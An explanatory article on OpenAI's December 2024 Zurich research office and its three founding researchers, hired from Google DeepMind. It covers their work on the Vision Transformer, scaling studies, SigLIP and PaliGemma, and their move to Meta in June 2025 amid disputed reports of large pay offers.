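# OpenAI's Zurich office and the hiring of Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai

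## What OpenAI announced in December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a research office in Zurich, to be started by Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, computer-vision researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind. In June 2025 all three left for Meta, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the departures, according to DealStreetAsia's *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'*.

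Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, in 2015. Google formed its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in 2023 by merging its in-house team, Google Brain, with DeepMind, a London company it already owned. Researchers' CVs from those years therefore often give both names for one employer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta are all frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models.

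Google was in Zurich long before its rivals. Telegrafi's *OpenAI expands presence in Europe* reports that the company had been there for two decades. When Google set up a European machine learning research team, it chose Zurich, where it said it already had its largest engineering office outside the United States. Engineers there had built technology behind the Knowledge Graph, the store of facts Google's search engine draws on. OpenAI was therefore recruiting in a city where Google had spent years gathering the kind of people OpenAI wanted.

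### The memo and the press release

OpenAI told its staff first, in an internal memo on Tuesday 3 December 2024. The magazine Wired reported the memo, and most later accounts are based on its report. One of them is *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*, by Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to foreign companies. It says OpenAI told employees that the three would lead the new office, but this is second-hand, and "lead" may be too strong a word. On his web page, Beyer calls himself a co-founder of the office and gives his position as Member of Technical Staff, the ordinary title for researchers and engineers at OpenAI.

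The press release followed on Wednesday 4 December. Shortly after noon that day, Bluewin published *Technology Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024), a short report from the Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA. It said that three leading AI researchers would be working in the city and that OpenAI wanted to expand further in Europe. The German technology outlet heise online quoted the release at greater length in *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. The English version of that article is translated from German, so its quotations are reliable for OpenAI's meaning but less so for its exact words. On 5 December, The Decoder updated *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work* with OpenAI's description of the new unit's first task.

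### Who the three were

Beyer was a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. OpenAI presented him as an expert in robust, scalable models that handle several kinds of data together. He was born in 1988, grew up in Belgium and studied computational engineering at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. He began a doctorate there in high-performance computing but dropped it within six months because, in his words, quantum physics "weren't fun". He then switched to a doctorate in computer vision for mobile robots, which he finished in 2018. During his studies he did two summer internships at Google in Los Angeles.

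According to Beyer's CV, last updated in July 2024, he joined Google in Zurich in July 2018. For the first couple of years he worked on the design of vision models and on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large, general set of data. From about 2021 he co-led the team working on images and language together, and the development of its code. OpenAI hired him to do the same kind of work, which he had by then been doing for about three years.

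Kolesnikov had the same job title as Beyer, and OpenAI gave his field as deep learning for visual recognition and analysis. He received his doctorate in 2018 from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), where he was in Christoph Lampert's research group. ISTA says he worked there on systems that learn by themselves to interpret images and videos, then moved to Google in Zurich. The institute gave him its alumni award for 2022. Kolesnikov lists generative image models and weakly supervised learning, which trains models on rough or incomplete labels, as topics of his doctorate. He also enjoys building the software that research runs on.

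Zhai held a "senior staff" title, one rank above the other two. OpenAI credited him with long experience in multimodal learning and computer vision.

The release describes the three men separately, which makes them sound more different than they were. Beyer selected 19 papers for his CV, and all three men co-wrote 15 of them, the earliest from 2019. OpenAI had hired an existing team that had worked together for at least five years, which probably explains its interest better than any of the individual profiles.

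### What OpenAI wanted them for

The stated purpose was multimodal AI, which OpenAI defined, as quoted by The Decoder, as AI that can "understand and combine different types of information like text, images, and sound". For example, if a washing machine stops and shows an error code, its owner has to type a description of the display into a text-only model. With a multimodal model, the owner can photograph the panel and ask aloud what is wrong. The model must read the code in the picture, work out that the spoken question is about that code, and answer it. Combining different types of information is harder than understanding each one separately. A program that labels photographs and another that transcribes speech do not together make a multimodal model.

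OpenAI tied this work to its main goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In the release, as quoted by heise online, the company said multimodal research was central to developing AI that is general, safe and useful to everyone. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said the three researchers' expertise would be critical for building "technologies capable of learning from the world" and for more complex interactions with users.

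In the passages the press quoted, OpenAI asserted that adding images and sound brings a model closer to general intelligence, but gave no argument for it. One argument would be that people learn much of what they know by looking and listening, and that much of their work involves screens, diagrams, objects and conversations as well as written text. A system confined to text would miss a good deal of that.

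According to The Decoder's update, the Zurich unit would initially focus on multimodal research, which left OpenAI free to change its focus later. The heise online reporter found it unclear which part of OpenAI's development work would go to Switzerland. OpenAI had named a field of research but no product or model that the office would contribute to.

### Why Zurich, and what the other offices did

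Chen publicly explained the choice of Zurich in a statement to the newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, which Greater Zurich Area reproduced. He said OpenAI was delighted to open an office in the city, "which has developed into a leading European technology center". Swissinfo's *How US heavyweights can help grow the Swiss AI sector* quoted the same phrase and added that Google, Apple and the chip maker Nvidia already had AI research offices in Switzerland.

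A more practical reason is that the three already worked in Zurich, Beyer for more than six years. To hire them, OpenAI had to either persuade them to move or open an office there. The Decoder described the new office as part of the effort to use their expertise, so it is fairly safe to infer that OpenAI chose the city because of them. Chen's remark is compatible with this, since the researchers were part of what made Zurich a technology centre.

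Zurich became OpenAI's fifth European site, and the network was young:

| City | When | What is on record about its role |
|---|---|---|
| London | Announced June 2023 | First office outside the United States; research from the start |
| Dublin | A few months after London | First base in the European Union |
| Paris | Announced as open, November 2024 | First office in continental Europe |
| Brussels | Among the planned offices in October 2024 | Seat of the main EU institutions |
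| Zurich | Announced December 2024 | Research, at first on multimodal AI |

The order of the first two comes from The Next Web (2024), which also listed Paris, Brussels, New York, Seattle and Singapore among the offices OpenAI was preparing that October. OpenAI (2024) announced the Paris office on 15 November, less than three weeks before it announced the Zurich one. The Zurich office was part of a broader, rapid expansion.

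The Zurich office's purpose set it apart from most of OpenAI's other European offices. heise online remarked that the existing ones were less concerned with developing new technology. That description fits Dublin better than London. OpenAI (2023) spoke of extending its "research and development footprint" when it announced the London office, whereas its Dublin announcement was about supporting Ireland's national AI strategy and working with industry and start-ups. The description also fits Munich, where OpenAI (2025) opened an office on 22 May 2025 to support its German users. heise online's *Charm offensive* reported that the company planned no research in Munich and seemed to prefer Zurich for that. Zurich was thus the second European city where OpenAI publicly committed to research, and the only one of the five that it introduced by naming scientists.

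In December 2024, people outside OpenAI could not tell how large the Zurich office would become. Coverage of the announcement named the three hires but gave no staff target, budget or lease length. The announcement is good evidence of what OpenAI intended, whom it had hired and how it wanted people to understand the work, since OpenAI knew these things best and had little reason to misstate them. It is not evidence of results, because there were none yet. OpenAI has been more forthcoming about other offices. The Munich office had a reported staff of ten, and in April 2026 OpenAI said it had around 200 employees in London and would move to a new building there with room for 544, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

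### When the office began work

The announcement has a firm date. The start of work does not, and the accounts disagree.

Two reports from June 2025 put the opening in late 2024. OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers* says the three set up the office "late last year", and The Decoder's article on the move to Meta says they opened it at the end of 2024. Both mentioned the date only as background, and either could have mistaken the date of the press release for the date of the opening.

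Reports from that week mostly used the future tense. Bluewin wrote that the three would be working in Zurich, and The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was setting up the office. Benjamin gave the most specific account in *OpenAI Expands to Zurich amid AI Regulations Scrutiny*, on the cryptocurrency site Coinspeaker, reporting that the office had opened but that the researchers would start "in the coming weeks". The article is weak evidence on its own, because it also counts Zurich among OpenAI's operations in the European Union, to which Switzerland does not belong.

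The best available source is Beyer's own web page, where he dates the work of establishing the office and its research team to "ca 2025", and his time co-leading the multimodal team at Google to about 2021 to 2024. These dates agree with Benjamin's "coming weeks", but they are imprecise. The "ca" is Beyer's own and he gives no months, so he may have started in mid-December and rounded up to the new year. He also hasn't kept the page fully up to date, since a short biography further down still has him at Google DeepMind.

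Other sources do not establish when the Zurich office began operating. When OpenAI announced its plans for Munich, McKay's *OpenAI Announces a Munich Office* listed Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels as the company's existing European locations, but not Zurich. The Zurich office may not have been running yet, or the list may have been out of date. By the time the Munich office opened, heise online included Zurich among the existing sites. OnlineInfo.ch's *Wu Robert Jaylin*, an extract from Swiss commercial-register data printed in June 2026, shows an active company called OpenAI Switzerland GmbH in Zurich but gives no founding date. Even a founding date would not show when the office began operating, because a company can register months before or after its first employee starts work.

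OpenAI most likely announced the office on 3 and 4 December 2024, and the three probably started there around the turn of the year or early in 2025. Their exact start date is uncertain, but it matters somewhat for judging the office, because if they started in January, the founding team had been at OpenAI for less than six months when Meta hired them.

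## What the three researchers had published

The Decoder credited the trio with progress in scaling computer-vision models and with developing the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image model that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Between 2020 and 2024, they and their colleagues at Google published papers on designing ViT, measuring how it improves with size, training it to match pictures with captions, and connecting it to a language model.

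### The Vision Transformer

Until 2020 the best image models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to pick out edges, textures and eventually objects. Language models already used the transformer, a design in which every word can draw information directly from every other word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied a nearly unmodified transformer to images.

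The obstacle was cost. A transformer compares every element of its input with every other, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, or about 2.5 billion pairs. Using patches instead of pixels makes the number manageable. For an image of that size, the model works as follows:

1. It cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Fourteen fit along each side, which gives 196 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
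2. It multiplies each list by a learned matrix. The result is one vector per patch, the equivalent of the vector that a language model assigns to a word.
3. It adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, because the transformer would otherwise have no information about where in the image a patch came from. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front, making 197.
4. It passes the 197 vectors through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the smallest version. In each layer the vectors exchange information through attention, and a small neural network then processes each one separately.
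5. It feeds the final state of the class token to a classifier, which outputs a label such as "cat".

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch's vector. The score between patch i and patch j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new vector for patch i is the weighted sum of all the values. A patch showing a dog's ear can therefore take in information from a patch showing its tail in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of a picture.

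Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their models with two strong convolutional networks. One of these, BiT-L, was earlier work by Kolesnikov, Beyer, Zhai and others, so the team was trying to beat a model that some of its own members had built. ImageNet is a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A TPU core-day is one core of a TPU, Google's AI chip, running for one day.

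| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training cost (TPUv3 core-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | Vision Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | Vision Transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4 to 88.5% | 12,300 |

The gain in accuracy was tiny, but the saving in compute was large. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pointed out that some of that saving could have come from differences in training schedule or optimiser, so they ran a controlled comparison. It gave a safer figure, with Vision Transformers needing about two to four times less compute than convolutional networks for the same performance.

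The advantage depended on very large training sets. Convolutional networks are built to assume that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame. A Vision Transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples. When the team trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, its models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. The larger models showed their full benefit only with JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of 303 million labelled images. Few organisations outside Google had such a collection, so the team's early results were partly due to working there.

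The paper has twelve authors. Besides Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, they are Mostafa Dehghani, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Sylvain Gelly, Georg Heigold, Neil Houlsby, Matthias Minderer, Thomas Unterthiner, Jakob Uszkoreit and Dirk Weissenborn. Houlsby later went to Anthropic in Zurich.

### How far the model scales

Results in the 2020 experiments had shown no sign of levelling off, so Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) scaled up further in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They varied model size from 5 million to 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), the training set from 1 million to 3 billion images, and compute from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days. They then measured how well each model adapted to new classification tasks.

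Size, data and compute had to grow together. The smallest models gained nothing from additional images. A mid-sized model could not get its error rate below 27% with 30 million images but reached 19% with a larger set. Along the frontier of the best models for each budget, the results roughly fitted the formula

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

where E is the error rate, C is compute, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The constant d reflects the fact that even a model with almost no training gets some answers right. A formula like this lets a lab estimate from cheap runs what an expensive one will deliver, and a company about to spend heavily on training has an obvious use for people who can produce one.

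The largest model, ViT-G/14, had nearly two billion parameters and reached 90.45% on ImageNet, a record at the time. Given only ten labelled examples per class, it still reached 84.86%. On ObjectNet, another image-recognition test, it scored about 70.5%, below the 72.3% scored by CLIP, a model OpenAI had published the same year.

The usual optimiser stores two extra numbers for every parameter, which for this model would have added 16 GiB of memory to the 8 GiB needed for the parameters. As part of the engineering work, Zhai and colleagues modified a different optimiser so that the extra memory was only half the size of the model.

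They also acknowledged that their main experiments used a private Google dataset, JFT-3B, although the same pattern appeared on a public set of about 13 million images. They warned that their conclusions might not hold for larger models or other designs. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a model more than ten times larger. All three of OpenAI's later hires were among its roughly 40 authors.

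### Matching images to captions

A classifier can only choose from the labels it was trained on. To avoid that limit, researchers used the captions that accompany pictures on the web. One network turns an image into a vector x and another turns a caption into a vector y, both scaled to length 1. Training pushes the two vectors together when the caption belongs to the image and apart when it does not. The trained system can then classify a photograph without any labelled examples, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

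OpenAI's CLIP had made this method popular. CLIP's training treats the task as multiple choice: within each batch of training examples, all the captions compete for each image and all the images compete for each caption. The calculation needs totals over the whole batch, which is awkward when the batch is spread over many chips. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced it with a separate yes-or-no question for every possible pair. They called the result SigLIP. For a batch of n images and n captions, the quantity to minimise is

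loss = −(1/n) × the sum over all pairs of log σ(z(t x·y + b))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. The product x·y measures how similar the two vectors are, and the model learns the scale t and the offset b during training. The formula follows the paper's pseudocode. The printed equation gives b the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since the team's starting value for b makes sense only with the pseudocode's sign.

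A batch of two might contain images of a dog and a car with their captions. With t = 10 and b = −5, if the true pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the false pairs 0.1, a true pair gives 10 × 0.9 − 5 = 4. A false pair gives 10 × 0.1 − 5 = −4, and multiplying by its label of −1 gives 4. Each of the four pairs therefore contributes −log σ(4), or about 0.018. Their sum is about 0.073, which is divided by the batch size of two to give a loss of about 0.036.

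If the captions of the dog and the car are swapped, the similarities stay the same but the labels change places. Every pair then contributes −log σ(−4), or about 4.018, and the loss rises to about 8.04. Training adjusts the two networks to lower this loss.

In real training the offset starts at −10. A batch of about 16,000 contains 268 million false pairs and only 16,000 true ones, so a model that initially rates nearly every pair as false is already mostly correct. Without that starting point, the model would begin by rating false pairs as far too likely to be true, and the first training steps would go into correcting that error.

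The most practical finding was that a batch size of about 32,000 was enough. Zhai and colleagues tested batches of up to one million and found that the benefit of larger batches faded quickly, though many researchers had believed that this kind of training kept improving as batches grew. Their method clearly beat the multiple-choice version at batch sizes below 16,000 and was nearly equal to it at large sizes. It also needed less memory. Four chips could hold a batch of 4,096 with SigLIP but only 2,048 with a comparable CLIP model. Laboratories with modest hardware could therefore train competitive models.

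The released models were also strong for their size. A SigLIP image encoder with 400 million parameters reached 83.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled examples, while a rival with five billion parameters reached 82.0%. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that the rest of a multimodal model can use, and this one became a common choice.

### Joining an image encoder to a language model

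SigLIP can score how well a caption fits an image, but it needs a language model to write captions or answer questions. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) combined the 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder with Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google. The result is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text, with fewer than three billion parameters in total.

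The encoder turns a 224-pixel image into 256 vectors. A single learned matrix converts each one to the length of Gemma's word vectors, and the model places them before the user's question as if they were 256 extra words. Gemma then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The team also tried a more elaborate connector than the single matrix and found no benefit.

Most groups at the time froze the image encoder while training the combined system, to avoid damaging it. Beyer and colleagues trained everything together on a billion examples, raising the encoder's learning rate slowly at the start so that the untuned language model would not damage it. After fine-tuning, the models with frozen and unfrozen encoders did equally well on average. During pre-training, the model with the unfrozen encoder was better at tasks involving the position of objects, a known weakness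 of encoders trained only to match captions.

The team tested PaliGemma on almost 40 tasks and reported performance comparable to much larger Google models, including the 562-billion-parameter PaLM-E. Increasing image resolution from 224 to 896 pixels raised its score on questions that required reading scanned documents from 43.7 to 84.8, while doubling the resolution added only about two points on general questions about photographs. On MMVP, a test built from pairs of similar-looking images, PaliGemma scored 47.3%, compared with 38.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4V.

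PaliGemma is a base model, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy for most of the tasks behind these scores. A copy that beats a general assistant at the task it was tuned for is not necessarily the better product.

In a side experiment, the PaliGemma team removed the SigLIP encoder and fed raw image patches straight into Gemma. This version performed clearly worse, but it improved with longer training, and the team called the approach a possible route to simpler models. The comparison favored the original, because SigLIP had been trained on 40 billion image-caption pairs and the version without it on at most one billion.

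### What the author lists show

The three researchers OpenAI was hiring in December 2024 had worked on every stage of getting images into a language model. The papers are much stronger evidence of this than of what each man did.

The Vision Transformer paper lists six equal technical contributors: Dosovitskiy, Beyer, Kolesnikov, Weissenborn, Zhai and Houlsby. Dosovitskiy and Houlsby also share credit for advising. OpenAI hired three of the six, so calling them the inventors of the Vision Transformer leaves out the other three. The scaling study credits Zhai, Kolesnikov and Beyer equally. SigLIP lists Zhai and Beyer as equal contributors, with Kolesnikov and Basil Mustafa as co-authors. PaliGemma has 35 authors, with Beyer first and Zhai last. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually a senior leader.

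The marks suggest that Zhai and Beyer were more central than Kolesnikov to the work on images and captions. This is weak evidence, because teams negotiate the marks, and the marks do not record who had an idea, wrote the code or found a serious bug.

### How developers use the methods in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 these papers are old for a fast-moving field, and later work has long since broken their records. Some of their methods have dated more than others.

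The Vision Transformer is still standard. Most of Google's Gemma 4 models use one as their image encoder, with the same patch size of 16 as in 2020, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). SigLIP is also widely used, including outside Google. Gemma 3, from March 2025, uses the 400-million-parameter version and keeps it frozen while the language model trains, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). The Chinese model family Qwen3-VL started from the released weights of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and trained them further, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes.

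*PaliGemma 2* (2024) superseded PaliGemma within five months, in versions of 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) then introduced image understanding into the main Gemma family, which reduced the need for a separate model.

Whether a multimodal model needs a separately trained image encoder is an open question in 2026. Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, do without one, and *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) calls them the first large open-weight models of this kind to handle text, sound and images together. The PaliGemma team had tried the same approach in its side experiment.

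In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (November 2026), Ge, Li and Qiu trained small language models with and without a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. The encoder helped mainly with the arrangement of an image, above all with reading text. With the encoder, access to the image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%. Without it, access to the image raised accuracy by only two to three points. An encoder of the same design with random starting weights did not produce this gain, so the benefit came from the pre-training.

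*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which Beyer co-wrote at Meta, reached a different result. The team gave every design the same total compute, including the compute used to pre-train the encoder. An encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model then did as well as a pre-trained one. A model with no parameters reserved for vision did worse, even when the team enlarged it to make up the difference in size.

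Training length probably explains most of the conflict. Ge and colleagues stopped their run from random weights after 8 billion tokens, while Brown and colleagues' training budgets corresponded to between 56 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. If so, a pre-trained encoder such as SigLIP provides a head start that disappears with enough training. Developers with small budgets still have good reason to use one. A frontier lab can train for that long, so the released encoder is worth less to it than knowing how to design and test such systems.

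### Papers from the months at OpenAI

The three worked at OpenAI from around the start of 2025 until June of that year. At least two papers co-written by some or all of them came out in that period, and both describe Google projects.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025), the successor to SigLIP, was published in February 2025. It kept the yes-or-no loss and added training tasks such as writing captions, locating the objects a phrase describes and reconstructing hidden parts of an image. These were meant to fix the weakness with positions and fine detail. Zhai is listed as one of two project leads and Beyer as a core contributor, while Kolesnikov is not an author. A note beside Zhai's and Beyer's names reads "Work done while at Google DeepMind".

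Google's report on Gemma 3 followed in March. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists all three among the Gemma report's many authors in its references, though it misspells Zhai's first name. Papers often come out months after the work is finished, and people who change jobs in between are still credited.

Neither paper shows what the three worked on at OpenAI, which remains unclear. Papers are also an incomplete record, because OpenAI credits staff on the launch pages and in the system cards (safety and capability reports) of its models. Half a year is a short time to set up an office, finish a research project and publish it, and AI companies keep much of their work on commercial models secret. A lack of OpenAI papers from those months would not, therefore, show that the team had produced little.

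## The move to Meta and what remained of the office

On 25 June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai. According to OODA Loop, the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Meta did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment outside office hours. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the three had left but gave no further details, so for about a day the only sources for their move to Meta were anonymous.

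Beyer confirmed the move on Thursday in a post on X, which ITC.ua reproduced. He wrote "yes, we will be joining Meta" and then "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news", and tagged Kolesnikov and Zhai. The post is first-hand evidence about Beyer and nearly as good for the other two, since he was speaking for close colleagues who would see it.

Beyer also said he would stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), whose headline misnames Meta's superintelligence team. He had now changed employers twice in about half a year without leaving the city.

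The timing was awkward for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A week earlier he had said he was happy that none of "our best people" had accepted Meta's offers. On Tuesday, the day before the Journal's report, he told an audience he wasn't worried about the recruiting drive by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

### The dispute over signing bonuses

The figure Beyer denied came from Altman, who said in mid-June on his brother Jack's podcast Uncapped that Meta had made "giant offers" to many people at OpenAI. He described them as "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year" (quoted in Gerut (2025), *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*). A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining a company, separate from salary and from shares paid out over several years. Altman was not talking about the Zurich researchers in particular.

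Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied at a staff meeting on 26 June, the day of Beyer's post. "Sam is just being dishonest here", he said, according to The Verge's *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI*. Bosworth said the large offers went to a very small number of people, all for senior leadership roles in Meta's new team, and that the money was "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus. He added that Altman was making counter-offers himself, but did not deny that some packages were worth $100 million.

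The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, compared Altman's words with what newspapers had reported. Wired added a higher figure in early July. Together the accounts look like this:

| Account | Amount | What it covered | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, mid-June | $100 million | A signing bonus, with yearly pay even higher | His own statement |
| Wall Street Journal, 22 June | $100 million | A pay package | Stated as fact |
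| New York Times, late June | As high as $100 million | At least one formal offer | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
| The Information, late June | $10 million to $99 million | A cash signing bonus, with shares in the same range every year | Stated as fact, beside one unnamed researcher's account |
| Wired, early July | Up to $300 million over four years | A whole package, with over $100 million in the first year | Several people with direct knowledge |

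Most of these accounts are compatible if the signing bonus was only part of the package. For example, a recruit who got $20 million in cash on joining and $20 million in shares each year for four years would receive $100 million in total, but the signing bonus would be one-fifth of what Altman described. Siegler argued that paying it all upfront would make little sense for Meta, because the recruit could take the money and leave.

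Altman was probably right about the size of the largest offers but wrong about their form. The number of people who received them is less clear. Bosworth said there were very few, while Wired reported at least ten to OpenAI staff alone. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called such statements false and said others had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place".

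Both companies had reasons to be less than accurate about the size of Meta's offers. A high figure could help OpenAI by making Meta's real offers look disappointing and causing resentment among Meta employees on ordinary pay. When someone on X suggested that Altman had named the number so that recruits would feel underpaid, Beyer called it "a brilliant move". Meta had to reassure its existing staff. Gerut reported that their median pay in the previous year was 417,400 dollars and that Meta's best-paid executive, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received 25.5 million. A four-year package of 100 million would pay a researcher about as much per year as Olivan.

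The terms that Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai accepted are not public. Beyer denied a $100 million signing bonus, which leaves open a smaller bonus or a package that reaches that total over several years. Gerut's article went further than his post, stating that the three "aren't getting $100 million apiece". Her claim has slight support from Siegler, who wrote in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* on 2 July that everyone offered the very largest packages had apparently refused so far. The three had already accepted by then, so if Siegler was correct, their packages were smaller.

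### Why Meta was hiring

Meta had been a leader in open AI models, which outside developers can download and adapt, but its position was slipping in 2025. Its latest model had disappointed, and it had delayed its largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, over performance concerns. These problems reportedly led Zuckerberg to form a new research group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025). The group's goal was superintelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

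Zuckerberg led much of the recruiting himself. In June, Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg also tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two OpenAI co-founders, but neither joined.

On 30 June, five days after the Journal's report on the Zurich researchers, Zuckerberg announced in a memo to staff that all of Meta's AI work would move into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, reported that the division took in the existing teams for foundation models (large general models on which other products are built), AI products and long-term research, and added a lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief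 executive of the software platform GitHub, took charge of products and applied research.

Meta's superintelligence division later had four parts, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*: TBD Lab, the long-term research group FAIR, Products and Applied Research, and an infrastructure team. Early reports said that Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai would join the superintelligence effort but did not give their roles.

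Meta could afford this. Goldman put its advertising income at more than 40 billion dollars a quarter. But Wang was a start-up founder, not a computer scientist, and Goldman thought his appointment might be unpopular with Meta's own researchers, many of whom had already left. Experienced scientists from outside could make up for some of this. Three who had already built and scaled models together would have been an obvious choice, although Meta did not publicly explain why it wanted them.

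### The other departures and OpenAI's response

Meta also hired other researchers from OpenAI. On 26 June, TechCrunch reported that Trapit Bansal, who had helped start OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), was going to Meta. The next day Meta signed Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune that cited unnamed people. In the same week, OpenAI lost the founders of an office devoted to multimodal research and Yu, who had led its Perception team.

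That made eight people in about two weeks, and Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* also gave that count. Zuckerberg named 11 recruits from several companies in his memo. Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, one fewer than reporters had already identified, so the memo is not a complete list. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung followed in July, according to Wired's sources. Later that month Zuckerberg made Zhao the division's chief scientist. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months. The Zurich team made up less than a quarter of them.

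Most of the researchers Meta approached did not leave, at least not immediately. The New York Times reported that Meta had contacted more than 45 OpenAI researchers in June. Some turned Meta down, and OpenAI reportedly tried to keep certain staff by offering them more money and greater scope in their work.

Mark Chen, who had welcomed the three to OpenAI in December 2024, was by now its chief research officer. On 28 June he wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". In the message, which Wired obtained and The Decoder summarised, Chen said that he, Altman and other leaders were talking "around the clock" to people with offers. He said OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" (revising pay), but that he would not keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others". Chen likened the hiring to theft, but OpenAI had itself hired the Zurich office's founders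 from a competitor half a year before.

Altman told staff that Meta's behaviour felt "somewhat distasteful", according to Gizmodo. In a post he later deleted, OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu called the loss of Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren "huge" and blamed the leadership for failing to keep them. He was not writing about the Zurich team, so his post doesn't show how people at OpenAI judged its loss.

The recruiting continued well after the summer. In December 2025 Chen said on a podcast that Meta had pursued half of the people who reported directly to him. He also said that Zuckerberg had delivered home-made soup to researchers he wanted to hire, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chen admitted that he had started bringing soup to recruits too.

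### Where the three were by late 2026

The evidence is best for Beyer. His X profile still named Meta in October 2026, and he co-wrote *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, the 2026 study of image encoders, while working there. He had therefore been at Meta for well over a year, at least twice as long as he had spent at OpenAI. The paper also shows that he was still working on connecting vision and language, the field OpenAI had hired him for.

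The best evidence of where Kolesnikov and Zhai work is still Beyer's post from June 2025. They may well have remained at Meta, since neither appears in the prominent reports of departures from the company. But reporters mostly cover senior or well-known people, so either could have left unreported. Their positions in late 2026 are therefore unconfirmed, and the fact that Beyer stayed doesn't show that they did.

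In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta said that its team had spent the previous nine months rebuilding how it designs and trains models, according to Fortune (2026). It claimed that Muse Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, with less than a tenth of the compute. The rebuilding therefore began around July 2025, at about the time the Zurich researchers joined. They could have contributed from the start, but neither these dates nor the credits on Meta's models establish that they did.

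The evaluation report that Meta (2026) published for Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July also leaves open whether Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai worked on the model. They are not listed as authors, but the report credits the safety and security teams that tested the model rather than listing the people who built it.

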